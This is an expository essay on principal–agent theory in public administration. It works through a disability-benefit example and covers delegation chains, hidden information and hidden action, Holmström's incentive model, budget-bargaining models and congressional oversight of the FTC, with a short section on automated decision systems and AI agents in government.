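# Principal–agent theory in public administration, from the classic model to automated decision systems

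## Delegation in government and the terms used to describe it

Principal–agent theory is about what happens when one party, the agent, does a task for another, the principal, who cannot fully see what the agent does or why. A client is the principal of a lawyer, for example, and shareholders are the principals of a chief executive. Scholars in economics and political science proposed the theory in the early 1970s, and it has since become a standard way to analyse how legislatures, ministers and managers direct public officials. *Agency Theory* (2005), an essay in the *Annual Review of Sociology*, traces the idea's spread from economics to business schools, political science, law and sociology. The theory is hard to apply to government because a public task usually passes through many people before anyone carries it out.

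### One benefit claim, from the voters to the caseworker

Suppose a warehouse worker in an imaginary country injures her back and applies for a disability benefit. The elected legislature has passed an act that grants the benefit to anyone whom illness or injury keeps from "suitable work" for a year or more. A minister has issued regulations under the act, and an agency has turned the regulations into a manual. The manager of a local office has passed the claim to a caseworker, who reads the file and decides. In this common arrangement, everyone between the voters and the caseworker is an agent of the party above and a principal of the party below.

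Voters know least. They choose a representative every few years on many issues, among which disability benefit may hardly figure, and few will ever learn who argued for the words "suitable work" or why. The legislature sees the minister's regulations but not the alternatives the minister rejected, or how hard the minister fought for money to run the scheme. The agency mostly sends the minister aggregate figures, such as claims received, claims paid and average wait. If the wait grows, the minister must answer the agency director's request for more staff, perhaps without knowing what the director may know about whether the cause is a staff shortage or a badly organised office.

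The agency monitors its local offices through monthly returns. A manager may give all the thick files to the most patient caseworker, or hint to staff that refusals cause less trouble than awards, and the returns would show neither. The manager, in turn, sees a closed file with a decision and a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph would look much the same whether or not the caseworker read the specialist's report to the end, or repeated a question when the claimant sounded confused on the telephone.

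The claimant knows more about her back than any of them, but she is not an agent in the chain because she does no task for the caseworker. As a voter, she is one of the principals at the top of the chain, though that may not help her much.

Political scientists divide the chain of delegation differently. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, Kaare Strøm, Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman compared all 17 West European parliamentary democracies since 1945 and separated four stages: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Describing the benefit claim takes a longer chain because most of its handling falls within the last of these stages.

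### Hidden information, hidden action and what they cost

Every gap in the example is a case of information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Theorists classify these gaps mainly by when they arise.

Sometimes the agent knows something about itself or the case that the principal does not know when delegating. Economists call this problem hidden information, or adverse selection. For example, an applicant for a caseworker's job may privately believe that most people with bad backs exaggerate, and a polite interview will not reveal this. *Agency Theory*, a review of the field by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), describes the usual remedies. The principal can screen applicants with tests, references and a period of probation, or look for signals that are hard to fake, such as a professional qualification. It can also arrange the job so that applicants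 sort themselves. Low pay during training, with a rise on completion, puts off people who are not serious about the work.

Once the work has begun, the manager also cannot tell whether the caseworker reads each file or skims it. This is hidden action, or moral hazard, in which the principal cannot observe what the agent does after the task is delegated. Zhang and Papagiannidis name two further conditions for this to cause a problem: the agent's interests differ from the principal's, and no contract can specify all the conduct that matters. If the caseworker cared about every claim exactly as the manager does, the manager would not need to worry about being unable to observe the work.

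The distinction is also useful higher up the chain of delegation. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, an article with the same title as the later book, argued that parliamentary government may be particularly suited to problems of adverse selection but is a less certain remedy for moral hazard. A party can watch its members for years before one of them becomes a minister, but once in office, the minister answers to a majority that has its own reasons not to scrutinize the minister too closely.

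Monitoring is anything the principal does to learn how the agent has acted. The manager can reread a sample of files, listen to calls, or count how many refusals are overturned on appeal. The alternative is an incentive contract, which ties the agent's reward or penalty to something the principal can observe. Which works better depends largely on what is easy to measure. Zhang and Papagiannidis explain that when conduct is fairly visible and results are slow or noisy, fixed salaries, process rules and audits are preferable because they do not make the agent bear the risk of events outside its control. Benefit decisions seem to fit this description, since a wrong refusal may come to light only on appeal, many months later, and some claimants never appeal.

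Agency loss is the difference between what the principal gets and what it would get if the agent did exactly as the principal wished. It excludes errors that even a perfectly faithful agent would make. Suppose a perfectly faithful caseworker, working through 1,000 claims with the evidence on file, would decide 940 correctly and get the other 60 wrong because a hospital lost a letter or a claimant misremembered a date. If the actual caseworker skims some of the files and decides only 880 correctly, the agency loss is 60 correct decisions, although 120 claims were decided wrongly in total.

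If a senior colleague now rechecks one file in ten, and the prospect of a recheck raises the number of correct decisions to 920, the loss falls to 20, but the office has paid for the colleague's time. Economists therefore often use a broader measure, agency costs, which is the sum of the remaining loss, the principal's spending on monitoring, and the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct. A principal that wants to keep this sum low will usually stop adding checks well before the loss reaches zero.

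Discretion is the range of decisions an official or agency may take without breaking the law or an order. Suppose a benefits manual does not say whether a desk job forty miles away is suitable work for a claimant who cannot lift boxes, might be able to work at a desk, and may have no way to get there. One caseworker may award the benefit and another refuse it, and neither has disobeyed anyone. A caseworker who only skims the file has disobeyed, because the manual forbids it. But a careful refusal and a hasty one can look the same to a manager, so a principal that grants discretion for good reasons also makes disobedience harder to detect. A longer manual helps only with the cases its writers can foresee.

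### How public administration argued about it first

Concern about delegation in government is much older than principal–agent theory. Woodrow Wilson's *The Study of Administration* (1887) argued that politics should set the tasks of administration but should not manipulate its offices. Wilson, a political scientist who later became US president, was writing against a system in which winning parties gave government jobs to their supporters. He thought self-government did not require citizens to have a hand in everything, just as the head of a household need not cook the dinner. In his view, administrators, like a cook managing the fires and ovens, needed a good deal of freedom in how they did their work.

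"All sovereigns are suspicious of their servants", Wilson wrote, and the sovereign people were no exception. Wilson wanted to turn this suspicion into vigilance by making it clear who was responsible for what. That depended on how a government distributed authority, a question Wilson thought possibly more important in a democracy, where officials serve many masters. Wilson concluded that officials should have large powers, because the public can easily watch power held by the head of a service but struggles to tell whom to blame when power is divided. In the later vocabulary of principal–agent theory, Wilson wanted to make monitoring easier by concentrating discretion. That may work for the director of the benefit agency, but it does much less for monitoring the caseworker, whom the public could not identify.

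Scholars still disagree about how strictly Wilson meant to separate politics from administration. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, defends the view that he wanted them separate in both theory and practice, which some historians deny. Overeem also grants that the essay, now famous, attracted little attention for four or five decades and that Wilson himself thought it slight.

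Wilson wanted to protect administration from party politicians. The German sociologist Max Weber feared the reverse, that officials would come to rule the politicians. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber (1921) described the modern office by its fixed areas of authority, hierarchy of supervision, written files, general rules and the expert training of its staff. That training also makes officials hard to command. Weber held that their political master is a dilettante facing experts, whether the master is a king, a parliament or a whole people with the right to dismiss its officials. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. According to Weber, Frederick the Great of Prussia's decrees on abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

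Weber was describing information asymmetry, though he didn't use the term. He also noticed that a constitutional king can control the experts better than an absolute monarch can, because public criticism of the administration gives the king a second source of information. Weber expected a particular kind of honour from officials. As Overeem explains it, an official who disagrees with an order should object and then, if the superior insists, carry it out as well as possible. In Weber's view, a politician who behaved this way would deserve contempt, because a politician has to take personal responsibility for a cause.

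By the 1930s American scholars increasingly doubted the separation of politics from administration. Luther Gulick pointed out in 1933 that a government employee with any discretion inevitably makes policy, and Overeem traces much of the later criticism to this argument. For example, a caseworker who decides whether a desk job forty miles away is suitable work is also deciding, in a small way, whom the benefit is for. Paul Appleby added in 1949 that officials at each level of a hierarchy regard what they and their superiors settle as "policy" and what they can leave to subordinates as "administration". A decision that a minister regards as administration is therefore policy to the manager who makes it.

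The best-known debate on the subject came after Gulick's work and before Appleby's. If officials make policy, something has to keep them responsible, and Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, argued in 1940 that the more effective check lay within the officials themselves. He thought that legislatures could not direct modern administration in detail but that professional standards could, because fellow experts can tell good work from bad. A conscientious official would also attend to what the public wanted. Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied in 1941 that a sense of duty was no substitute for outside control. He argued that elected representatives should define officials' duties as closely as was technically feasible and be able to punish those who strayed. He also objected that Friedrich relied on evidence from foreign policy, which was not a typical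 field of government.

*Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, a later reading of the exchange, distinguishes accountability, which means obeying orders, from responsibility, which means acting on a judgement of the greater good. For example, a regulation might stop the benefit of anyone who misses a medical appointment, and a claimant might miss hers because she is in hospital. Finer's ideal caseworker would stop the payment and report the fault in the regulation to those with authority to change it, while Friedrich's would look for a way to keep paying her.

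Both positions depend on what the principal may be unable to observe. Friedrich's relies on the official's conscience, which the agency cannot see when it recruits (hidden information). Finer's requires the legislature to know what officials do, which it often does not because it cannot observe their actions (hidden action). Neither of them had a way to work out how much outside control is worthwhile. Economists later made that question precise with a formal model based on six assumptions.

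### Where software enters the chain

Software can monitor an official, advise the official or make the decision. Monitoring software leaves the caseworker in charge of the claim. The office's computer system records that the caseworker opened the specialist's report and closed it forty seconds later, so a manager who reads the log can see an action that used to be hidden.

In the second role, as an adviser, the software shows the caseworker a score or a recommendation, which the caseworker may follow or depart from. Departing from it is called an override. In the third role, the software awards or refuses the benefit itself, and the claimant receives a letter that no official has read. The term "automated decision system" covers both roles. It is practical to treat them together because when a caseworker with sixty files a day never overrides the score, the software is in effect making the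 decisions. The software can also take on the watching role if it reports every override to the manager.

How the software arrives at its output also matters. The simplest software applies a fixed rule. If the benefit is 200 a week less half of any earnings, a programmer can code that formula exactly, and a claimant who earns 60 a week will get 170 in every office in the country. Anyone with access to the code can compare it with the regulations. But if the programmer misreads the earnings rule, every claimant with earnings gets the wrong amount.

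Nobody can write such a formula for "suitable work", but an agency can use a statistical prediction instead. It fits a model to thousands of past claims with known outcomes to find which features tended to go with which outcomes. For a new claim, the model then produces a probability, such as 0.7 that the claimant will still be unable to work in a year. Someone still has to choose how high the probability must be for an award. A threshold of 0.8 rather than 0.6 will mean fewer mistaken awards but more mistaken refusals. Someone also has to choose the outcome to predict. A model trained on caseworkers' past decisions, rather than on what later happened to the claimants, predicts what caseworkers would have decided, including their errors.

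An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. If told to get a claim ready for a decision, it might open the file, find that the specialist's report is missing, write to the hospital, read the reply and draft a letter. The agency sets the goal and limits which systems the AI agent may use, but leaves it to work out steps like these. This is more like a manager instructing a caseworker than a programmer writing a formula.

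An agency can use either a fixed rule or a prediction to monitor caseworkers or to decide claims. For instance, a fixed rule can flag every refusal that took less than five minutes, and a prediction with a threshold can decide claims with no caseworker present.

The word "agent" has two meanings here. In computing, it means a kind of program. In principal–agent theory, it means any person, organisation or machine that does a task for a principal. An AI agent that prepares benefit claims for a government agency fits both definitions. It is less clear whether the theory's predictions apply to it, because they were developed for agents whose goals differ from those of their principals.

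## 1963 to 1979: economists build the model

Economists built the central model of principal–agent theory between 1963 and 1979, thinking more about insurance policies and companies than about governments. The questions it addresses are older, and Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, begin their history near Adam Smith's time, with contracts in agriculture. The term "moral hazard" came from insurers, who used it from the late nineteenth century for the tendency of insured people to take less care. A household that is fully insured against burglary has less reason to lock its windows, and the insurer cannot see whether it does.

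Kenneth Arrow brought the problem into economic theory in 1963 with an article on medical care. A patient cannot judge most of what a doctor recommends, so she delegates the decision to the doctor. The insurer that pays the bill cannot easily tell whether the treatment was necessary. Arrow saw trust and the norms of the medical profession as a response to this lack of information, much as Friedrich in 1940 had relied on professional standards among officials.

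Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser asked in 1971 what kind of policy an insurer should write, given what it can observe. Bengt Holmström (2016) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that they studied insurance under several assumptions about information, including both moral hazard and adverse selection. If an insurer could see every precaution, it could cover losses in full on condition that the customer took care. An insurer that sees only the losses has to make the customer bear part of each loss, or the customer will have no reason to be careful. The customer then carries a risk that the insurer could have borne more easily. The later model has the same trade-off between protecting people from risk and motivating them.

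### Two theories at one university

Stephen Ross, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, extended the problem beyond insurance in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). He defined agency as any relationship in which one party acts for another in some set of decisions, and gave "the state and the governed" as an example. In his model, the agent chooses an act, the act and chance produce a payoff, and the agent receives a fee that depends on the payoff. The principal must find the fee schedule that leads the agent to choose the act that is best for the principal after the fee. The problem would be much less interesting if the principal could base the fee directly on the act and pay for the right one, but monitoring the act may cost more than it is worth.

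The agent in Ross's paper does not mind hard work and cares only about its fee, but it may disagree with the principal about which risks to take. For example, a manager who shares in a pension fund's gains but not in its losses will probably choose riskier investments than the pensioners would. Ross looked for cases in which the fee could remove this disagreement and still divide the risk efficiently. A fee that rises in a straight line with the payoff does both for any task, but only if the two parties' attitudes to risk match in a particular mathematical sense. For some tasks, these attitudes do not matter. If the payoff depends only on how close a forecaster comes to the true figure, both parties want the forecast to be as close as possible. In general, though, Ross found that motivating the agent loses some efficiency.

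Barry Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science at the same university, was also writing a theory of agency. He started from a remark the economist Armen Alchian made in 1965 about company owners. Detecting and policing managers' misconduct is expensive, so owners are better off tolerating misconduct that would cost more to stop than it costs them. Mitnick thought this was true of anyone who acts for anyone else. He argued that principals seldom get exactly what they want, because perfect compliance would cost more than it is worth, and that institutions form to cope with the remaining imperfection. One such institution is the norm that trustees and advisers should put their clients' interests first, which saves clients some of the cost of monitoring. A benefit office makes the kind of choice Mitnick described when it rechecks one file in ten and accepts the errors in the other nine.

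*Origin of the Theory of Agency* (Mitnick, 2006) is the fullest history of who originated what. Mitnick wrote it in the third person, but he was a participant and has a stake in the answer. He credits Ross with originating the economic theory of agency and himself with originating the institutional theory, independently and at roughly the same time. Mitnick dates his own work to the autumn of 1972. Early in 1973, a professor who heard his dissertation topic told him to talk to Ross, who had recently presented a paper on something with the same name. Mitnick reports that he first saw the paper when it was published that May, and that he and Ross then spoke briefly. Ross described the "ice cream cone problem", in which an agent must choose for a principal without knowing what the principal likes. Ross thought the problem insoluble without more information, but Mitnick thought that norms and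 other social mechanisms often supplied that information.

Mitnick's *Papers on the Theory of Agency* lists a paper for the 1973 meeting of the American Political Science Association and a 1975 article in *Public Choice*, which he describes as the first on the theory in a regular issue of any academic journal. The dates are on record, but it is harder to establish that he worked independently of Ross. Susan Shapiro's 2005 essay on agency theory in the *Annual Review of Sociology* describes the two theories as apparently independent, but she had many of Mitnick's papers and may have relied on them. Economists seem to have taken little notice of Mitnick's work. Holmström's lecture lists Ross, Spence, Zeckhauser and three others among the early contributors on moral hazard, but not Mitnick.

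### Agency costs in companies

Mitnick also objects to citing Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) as the origin of agency theory. He seems right, since they themselves cite Ross and refer to a growing literature. Their contribution was to apply the theory to companies and to introduce the broad measure of agency costs, which includes the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct. Ross had left that spending out. They also used "monitoring" broadly, to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation.

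If the sole owner of a company spends 1,000 of its money on a grander office than the business needs, she loses 1,000. If she first sells 40 per cent of the shares but keeps running the company, the same office costs her only 600, so she is more likely to want it. Investors can foresee this and will pay less for the shares. She therefore bears much of the expected loss when she sells, which gives her a reason to offer investors audited accounts or to accept limits on what she may spend. Jensen and Meckling used this kind of reasoning to explain why companies would volunteer for outside scrutiny.

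They thought the general problem existed in all organisations, including "governmental authorities and bureaus". But their argument about share prices does not apply easily to government. Nobody buys shares in a benefit agency, so its director does not pay for expected waste through a lower share price. A legislature that suspects waste may cut the agency's budget, but claimants could bear much of the loss.

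The paper was poorly received at first. In *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, Gindis (2020) dates the first draft to mid-1973 and describes, partly from interviews with Jensen, how colleagues at the University of Rochester accused Jensen and Meckling of plagiarising Alchian. One of these colleagues, the accounting scholar George Benston, asked what was new, since accountants had been talking about stewardship for decades. The *Bell Journal of Economics* rejected the paper in 1975. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, which Jensen had helped to found and was editing, published it the following year, and it became one of the most cited papers in economics.

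### The hidden-action model

Jensen and Meckling wanted to explain the contracts that people actually sign, while other economists were still trying to work out the best contract. Holmström published the best-known solution in the *Bell Journal* three years after their paper. He had come to the subject through a job in his early twenties, collecting data from the factories of a Finnish conglomerate for a planning model to help head office allocate money. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plant the investment it needed, and he came to doubt the data.

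*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) built on work by the British economist James Mirrlees. In the model, the principal first offers a contract that states what it will pay for each possible result. If the agent accepts, the agent chooses how much effort to make, which the principal cannot see. Chance then also affects the result. Both parties see the result, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes. Neither party has private information when they sign, so this is a model of hidden action, not hidden information.

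In Holmström's later notation, *x* is the value of the result to the principal, *s(x)* the payment, *e* the agent's effort, *c(e)* the cost of that effort to the agent, and *u* the agent's utility from money. *U* is the utility the agent could get elsewhere, and E stands for an average over what chance may do. The principal chooses the contract, and the effort it wants the contract to produce, so as to

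maximise E[*x* − *s(x)* | *e*]

subject to

E[*u(s(x))* | *e*] − *c(e)* ≥ *U*, and

E[*u(s(x))* | *e*] − *c(e)* ≥ E[*u(s(x))* | *e′*] − *c(e′)* for every other effort *e′*.

The condition with *U* is the participation constraint, which requires the contract to be at least as good for the agent as going elsewhere. The last line is the incentive constraint. Because the agent chooses its effort unobserved, the effort the principal wants must leave the agent at least as well off as any other. If the principal could see the effort, it could drop the incentive constraint and make payment conditional on the right effort.

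"Effort" can mean any conduct that helps the principal and that the agent would rather avoid, such as telling a rude claimant about an allowance he has forgotten to apply for.

### A doctor reviews old claims

Suppose the law requires the benefit agency to review a batch of old disability claims, and the agency hires a retired doctor to do it. She can read the files carefully or skim them. Auditors later either accept the batch, which counts as success, or reject it, and the agency must redo the work. They accept with probability 0.8 if she reads carefully and 0.4 if she skims. Even careful reviews sometimes fail because hospital records are missing.

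The agency is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average cost. The doctor's utility is the square root of her wage, minus 2 if she reads carefully instead of skimming. The square root makes her risk-averse. A wage that is equally likely to be 64 or 144 averages 104 but gives her an average utility of 10, the same as a certain wage of 100. Other work would also give her a utility of 10.

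If the agency can see whether she reads the files carefully, it pays her a fixed wage on condition that she does. The wage must give her a utility of 12, which is the 10 she could get elsewhere plus 2 to make up for the effort of careful reading. That takes a wage of 144. If the agency only wanted her to skim, a wage of 100 would be enough.

If it cannot see her reading, she will skim under a fixed wage of 144, because skimming gives her a utility of 12 and careful reading gives her 10, so her pay has to depend on what the auditors find. Careful reading lowers her utility by 2 but raises the chance of success by 0.4. The incentive constraint therefore requires the wage for success to give her at least 5 more units of utility than the wage for failure (0.4 × 5 = 2). The participation constraint requires her utility from the wage to average at least 12 when she reads carefully. The wages that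 satisfy both at the lowest average cost give her a utility of 13 for success and 8 for failure, since 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12. Squaring these figures gives wages of 169 and 64, which average 148.

The agency loss is therefore 4, the difference between 148 and 144. In this example, the doctor reads every file, as the agency wishes, but the agency still loses 4 because it has to compensate her for the chance that missing records will cost her 105. The extra money leaves her no better off, since her average utility after subtracting the effort of reading is 10 in both cases.

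Perfect monitoring would bring the cost back to 144, so it is worth at most 4 to the agency. A supervisor who sat beside the doctor all day for a fee of 10 would remove the agency loss but leave the agency 6 worse off.

The agency might also decide that careful reading is not worth paying for. Careful reading raises the chance of success by 0.4. If the agency can observe the doctor's effort, careful reading costs 144 and skimming costs 100, so the extra 44 is worth paying only if success is worth over 110 more than failure. If effort is hidden, the extra cost is 48 and the threshold rises to 120. Suppose success is worth 115 more than failure. The agency would pay for careful reading if it could observe effort, but since it can't, it pays 100 and knowingly lets the doctor skim. An outsider who found the skimmed files might blame weak management, although the agency had chosen the cheapest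 arrangement available.

The agency loss disappears in some versions of the example. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring has no value if the agent is risk-neutral. Suppose the doctor didn't mind risk and wanted 100 to take the job, plus 44 to read carefully. Wages of 166 for success and 56 for failure would motivate her and average exactly 144. The loss also disappears if careful reviews always succeed. A failure would then prove that the doctor had skimmed, so the agency could promise 144 for success and 64 for failure and never have to pay the 64. Public officials probably fit neither case well, because most depend on their salaries and good work in government often has bad results.

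### Which evidence should affect pay

Holmström also derived a formula for the wage after each result. With two levels of effort, it compares how likely the result is if the agent makes low effort with how likely it is after high effort. Call this ratio *r*. In the doctor's case, the formula reduces to

square root of the wage = 12 + 2(1 − *r*).

Success is half as likely if she skims (0.4 against 0.8), so *r* is 0.5 and the formula gives a utility of 13. Failure is three times as likely if she skims (0.6 against 0.2), so *r* is 3 and the formula gives a utility of 8. Failure is the stronger evidence, so it moves her utility further from 12. The principal sets pay as if it were inferring the agent's effort from the result. Holmström found this surprising because the principal in the model has nothing to infer, since it already knows that the contract will make the agent work hard.

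The formula also shows what other information the contract should use. Suppose the parties can observe a signal besides the result, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved that a contract using the signal can make both parties better off if and only if the signal carries information about the agent's action that the result alone does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In the same year, Steven Shavell independently proved that informative signals are valuable.

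Suppose a colleague glances at the doctor's notes and calls them careful or careless. The colleague is a poor judge, who says "careful" with probability 0.6 if the doctor has read the files and 0.4 if she has skimmed them, whatever the auditors later decide. The best contract still bases the doctor's pay partly on this opinion, though that may seem unfair. Using it lowers her average wage from 148 to 147 and leaves her average utility at 10. The opinion is therefore worth 1 to the agency, which could share the saving with her.

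| What the agency observes | Wage for success | Wage for failure | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's effort | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| The result only | 169 | 64 | 148 |
| The result and the colleague's opinion | 169 if "careful", 153 if "careless" | 110 if "careful", 46 if "careless" | 147 |
| The result, and the opinion only after a failure | 163 | 109 if "careful", 44 if "careless" | 147.1 |

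The last row shows an arrangement Holmström suggested, in which the principal investigates only after a bad result. If the colleague looks at the notes only when the auditors reject the batch, the agency makes a fifth as many checks and keeps about nine-tenths of the saving. Many organisations do something fairly similar, holding an inquiry after something goes wrong and otherwise leaving people alone.

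Information about luck can also be valuable, even though the agent has no control over it. In one of Holmström's examples, a machine can break down because of a part the repairman maintains or a part he does not. If the principal can tell which part failed, the repairman should receive more when the fault was not his. For the same reason, the agency should check how many hospital records were missing before it cuts the doctor's wage. But if precautions affect only whether a burglary happens and not how much the burglar takes, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest, because the size of the loss gives no further evidence of whether the customer locked the windows.

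*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper, describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result on moral hazard, but the principle has limits that matter for public offices. Holmström pointed out that it does not tell the principal how much a signal is worth. In the example, the agency should pay no more than 1 per batch to have the colleague look at the notes every time. The principle also does not guarantee an improvement if administrative reasons restrict the contract to a few simple forms. An office that must pay everyone on a fixed scale may learn a lot about its staff but be unable to adjust their wages accordingly. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb later found that the gains from a more precise signal can fall towards zero, which might justify letting an employee's pay depend partly on luck.

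Some of the model's other implications are hard to believe. Mirrlees showed that if results follow a bell curve and penalties have no limit, a tiny chance of a terrible punishment can bring the agency loss arbitrarily close to zero. Extremely bad results are overwhelming evidence of low effort, so a careful agent has almost nothing to fear. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and no civil service could threaten its staff in this way. Under the formula, a better result can even earn the agent lower pay. This happens when a fairly good result usually means that times were easy and the agent slacked, while a worse one suggests hard work in difficult times.

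The basic model also gives the agent only one kind of effort to choose. Holmström and others later studied agents with several tasks and became more sceptical of performance pay.

### The six assumptions

In 2005 the political scientist Gary Miller identified six core assumptions in the standard model, and the doctor's contract depends on all of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) sets out each one.

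1. The agent's action affects the principal. Careful reading raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. A weaker effect makes motivation more expensive: if skimming succeeded with probability 0.6, the wages would have to be 196 and 16, and the average would rise from 148 to 160.

2. The principal cannot see the action and must judge by the outcome. This accounts for the whole difference between 144 and 148.

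3. The agent's preferences differ from the principal's. The doctor bears the cost of reading and the agency gets the benefit. If she enjoyed the work, or felt a duty to do it, strongly enough to cancel the cost of 2, she would read every file for a fixed wage of 100. Levinthal (1984), in *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations*, notes Arrow's observation that people do sometimes act morally where moral hazard would let them do otherwise, and that everyone may gain from it. The model leaves this out.

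4. One unified principal moves first and sets the terms. The agency alone decides that success means the auditors' acceptance, and it fixes both wages before the doctor opens a file. If the minister wanted a quick review and the legislature wanted a thorough one, success would no longer have a single value. Levinthal also cautions that agency models have little to say about organisations whose goals are ambiguous. When political scientists applied the model to legislatures and agencies, this was an obvious difficulty.

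5. Both parties know the game and act rationally. The agency needs to know the doctor's attitude to risk, her other opportunities, the cost of reading and the probabilities of success. Suppose it thought that careful reading cost her 1 instead of 2. It would offer about 132 for success and 81 for failure. She could then get a utility of 10 by skimming and only 9 by reading, so she would accept the offer and skim.

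6. The principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is why the doctor ends up with exactly 10. If she could bargain her way to 11, the agency would pay 169 for careful reading it could see and 173 on average for reading it couldn't. The agency loss would still be 4, but the agency would be 25 worse off in either case. Real principals may not press their advantage so far. In experiments by Whitford, Bottom and Miller, in *The (Negligible) Benefit of Moving First*, people in the principal's role made large concessions towards an equal split, and people in the agent's role were sometimes willing to punish those who did not.

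## 1971 to 1989: the model is applied to legislatures and agencies

In the hidden-action model, the principal sets the terms and the agent can only accept or refuse them. The economist William Niskanen nearly reversed these roles in his influential 1971 model of government agencies. He argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* that an agency head wants the largest possible budget and is the only one who knows what the agency's work costs, while the legislature knows only what the work is worth to it.

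The benefit agency might, for example, want money for local offices. It would open the cheapest and most useful ones first, so each further office would cost more and be worth less. With curves of the shape Niskanen used, *Q* offices might be worth 20*Q* − *Q*² million to the legislature and cost 4*Q* + *Q*² million to run. The best number would be four, which would be worth 64 million and cost 32 million. A fifth would add 11 million in value but 13 million in cost.

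Niskanen assumed that the legislature would pay up to the full value of whatever the agency promised to deliver. The agency head would therefore promise eight offices, the largest number the budget could cover. They would be worth 96 million and cost 96 million, so the public would get twice as many offices as it should and no net benefit. If offices were much cheaper to run, the agency would have money left over, and its head could spend it on unnecessary staff. Niskanen concluded that agencies with a monopoly make government too large, and he recommended more competition and more contracts with private firms.

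Strangely, the legislature in this model announces the most it would pay and then lets the agency choose. Niskanen explained this by arguing that legislatures leave such decisions to committees, whose members tend to want the service more than their colleagues do. The committee then offers the full legislature a choice between the committee's generous budget and nothing.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, replied that a budget is a joint decision and that Niskanen had modelled only the agency's side of it. (Gary Miller later listed the six assumptions of the standard model.) They kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-seeking agency head but let the committee choose how to bargain. For simplicity, they also assumed that the committee pays a flat price per unit.

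If the committee first discloses how many offices it would buy at each price, the agency head can work out which price brings in the most money. In the example, that price is 10 million per office. The committee orders five offices and pays 50 million, although the offices cost 45 million to run.

The committee can instead hide what it wants and ask how many offices the agency would run at each price. The agency head then can't tell whether exaggerating costs would raise or shrink the budget. At any price, the agency gets the largest budget by promising as many offices as the money will cover, which reveals the true cost. The committee can then order four offices at 8 million each.

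| How the legislature bargains | Offices | Budget (millions) | True cost (millions) | Net gain to the legislature (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It offers the full value and the agency chooses (Niskanen) | 8 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| A representative committee discloses its demand first | 5 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| A representative committee conceals its demand | 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The agency head is equally greedy and equally well informed in every row, so Miller and Moe blamed oversized government mainly on how legislatures organise themselves. Their model produces Niskanen's eight offices if the committee discloses its demand and its members want the service far more than everyone else. But they noted that studies of budgeting described the appropriations committees, which decide on spending, as frugal. They also doubted the case for private contractors. A monopoly contractor would run fewer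 than three offices under either kind of bargaining, because it wants a large profit, not a large budget.

A real committee would struggle to hide its demand for long, since the agency could learn something about it from each annual budget. Miller and Moe acknowledged this, but thought that changes in a committee's membership and in voters' concerns would make past budgets a less useful guide. They had shown that a legislature could control a well-informed agency, but not that the US Congress did.

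### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Many observers thought that Congress did not control regulatory agencies. Its committees seldom held hearings on the agencies and approved their budgets and appointments with little discussion, and committee members often seemed to know little about the agencies' work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson concluded that regulatory agencies operated with "substantial autonomy".

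Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, economists at Washington University in St. Louis, thought this evidence proved nothing. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a short account of their research, they argued that Congress controls agencies through incentives that are hard to see from outside. Committees reward cooperative agencies with money, influence the choice of their leaders, and hear about problems from staff and constituents. Congress saves hearings and investigations to punish agencies that get out of hand. If agencies know this and comply, Congress will rarely need to punish them. Hearings would therefore be rare whether Congress firmly controlled its agencies or neglected them.

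Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, looked at whether an agency's decisions changed when its overseers' preferences did. They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, because it had a reputation for being out of control. In the 1970s the FTC sued large oil companies and cereal makers, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Congress rebuked the commission in hearings in 1979, and over the next two years halted several of these projects and curbed the commission's powers.

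Weingast and Moran measured preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, gives members of Congress for supporting its positions. These scores alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Weingast and Moran then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the kinds of cases the commission brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of the cases concerned the Truth-in-Lending Act, a recent law to protect borrowers, and a smaller share concerned older causes, such as the labelling of furs and the protection of small shops from price discrimination.

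This suggested a different explanation for the clash of 1979. In 1976 the subcommittee had 14 members, with an average of 5.6 years' service on it. After that year's election it had six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average ADA score then fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. According to Weingast and Moran, the FTC had been doing what its old overseers wanted, and the new ones punished it for projects it could not drop quickly. As late as 1977, members of Congress had been complaining that the commission made rules too slowly.

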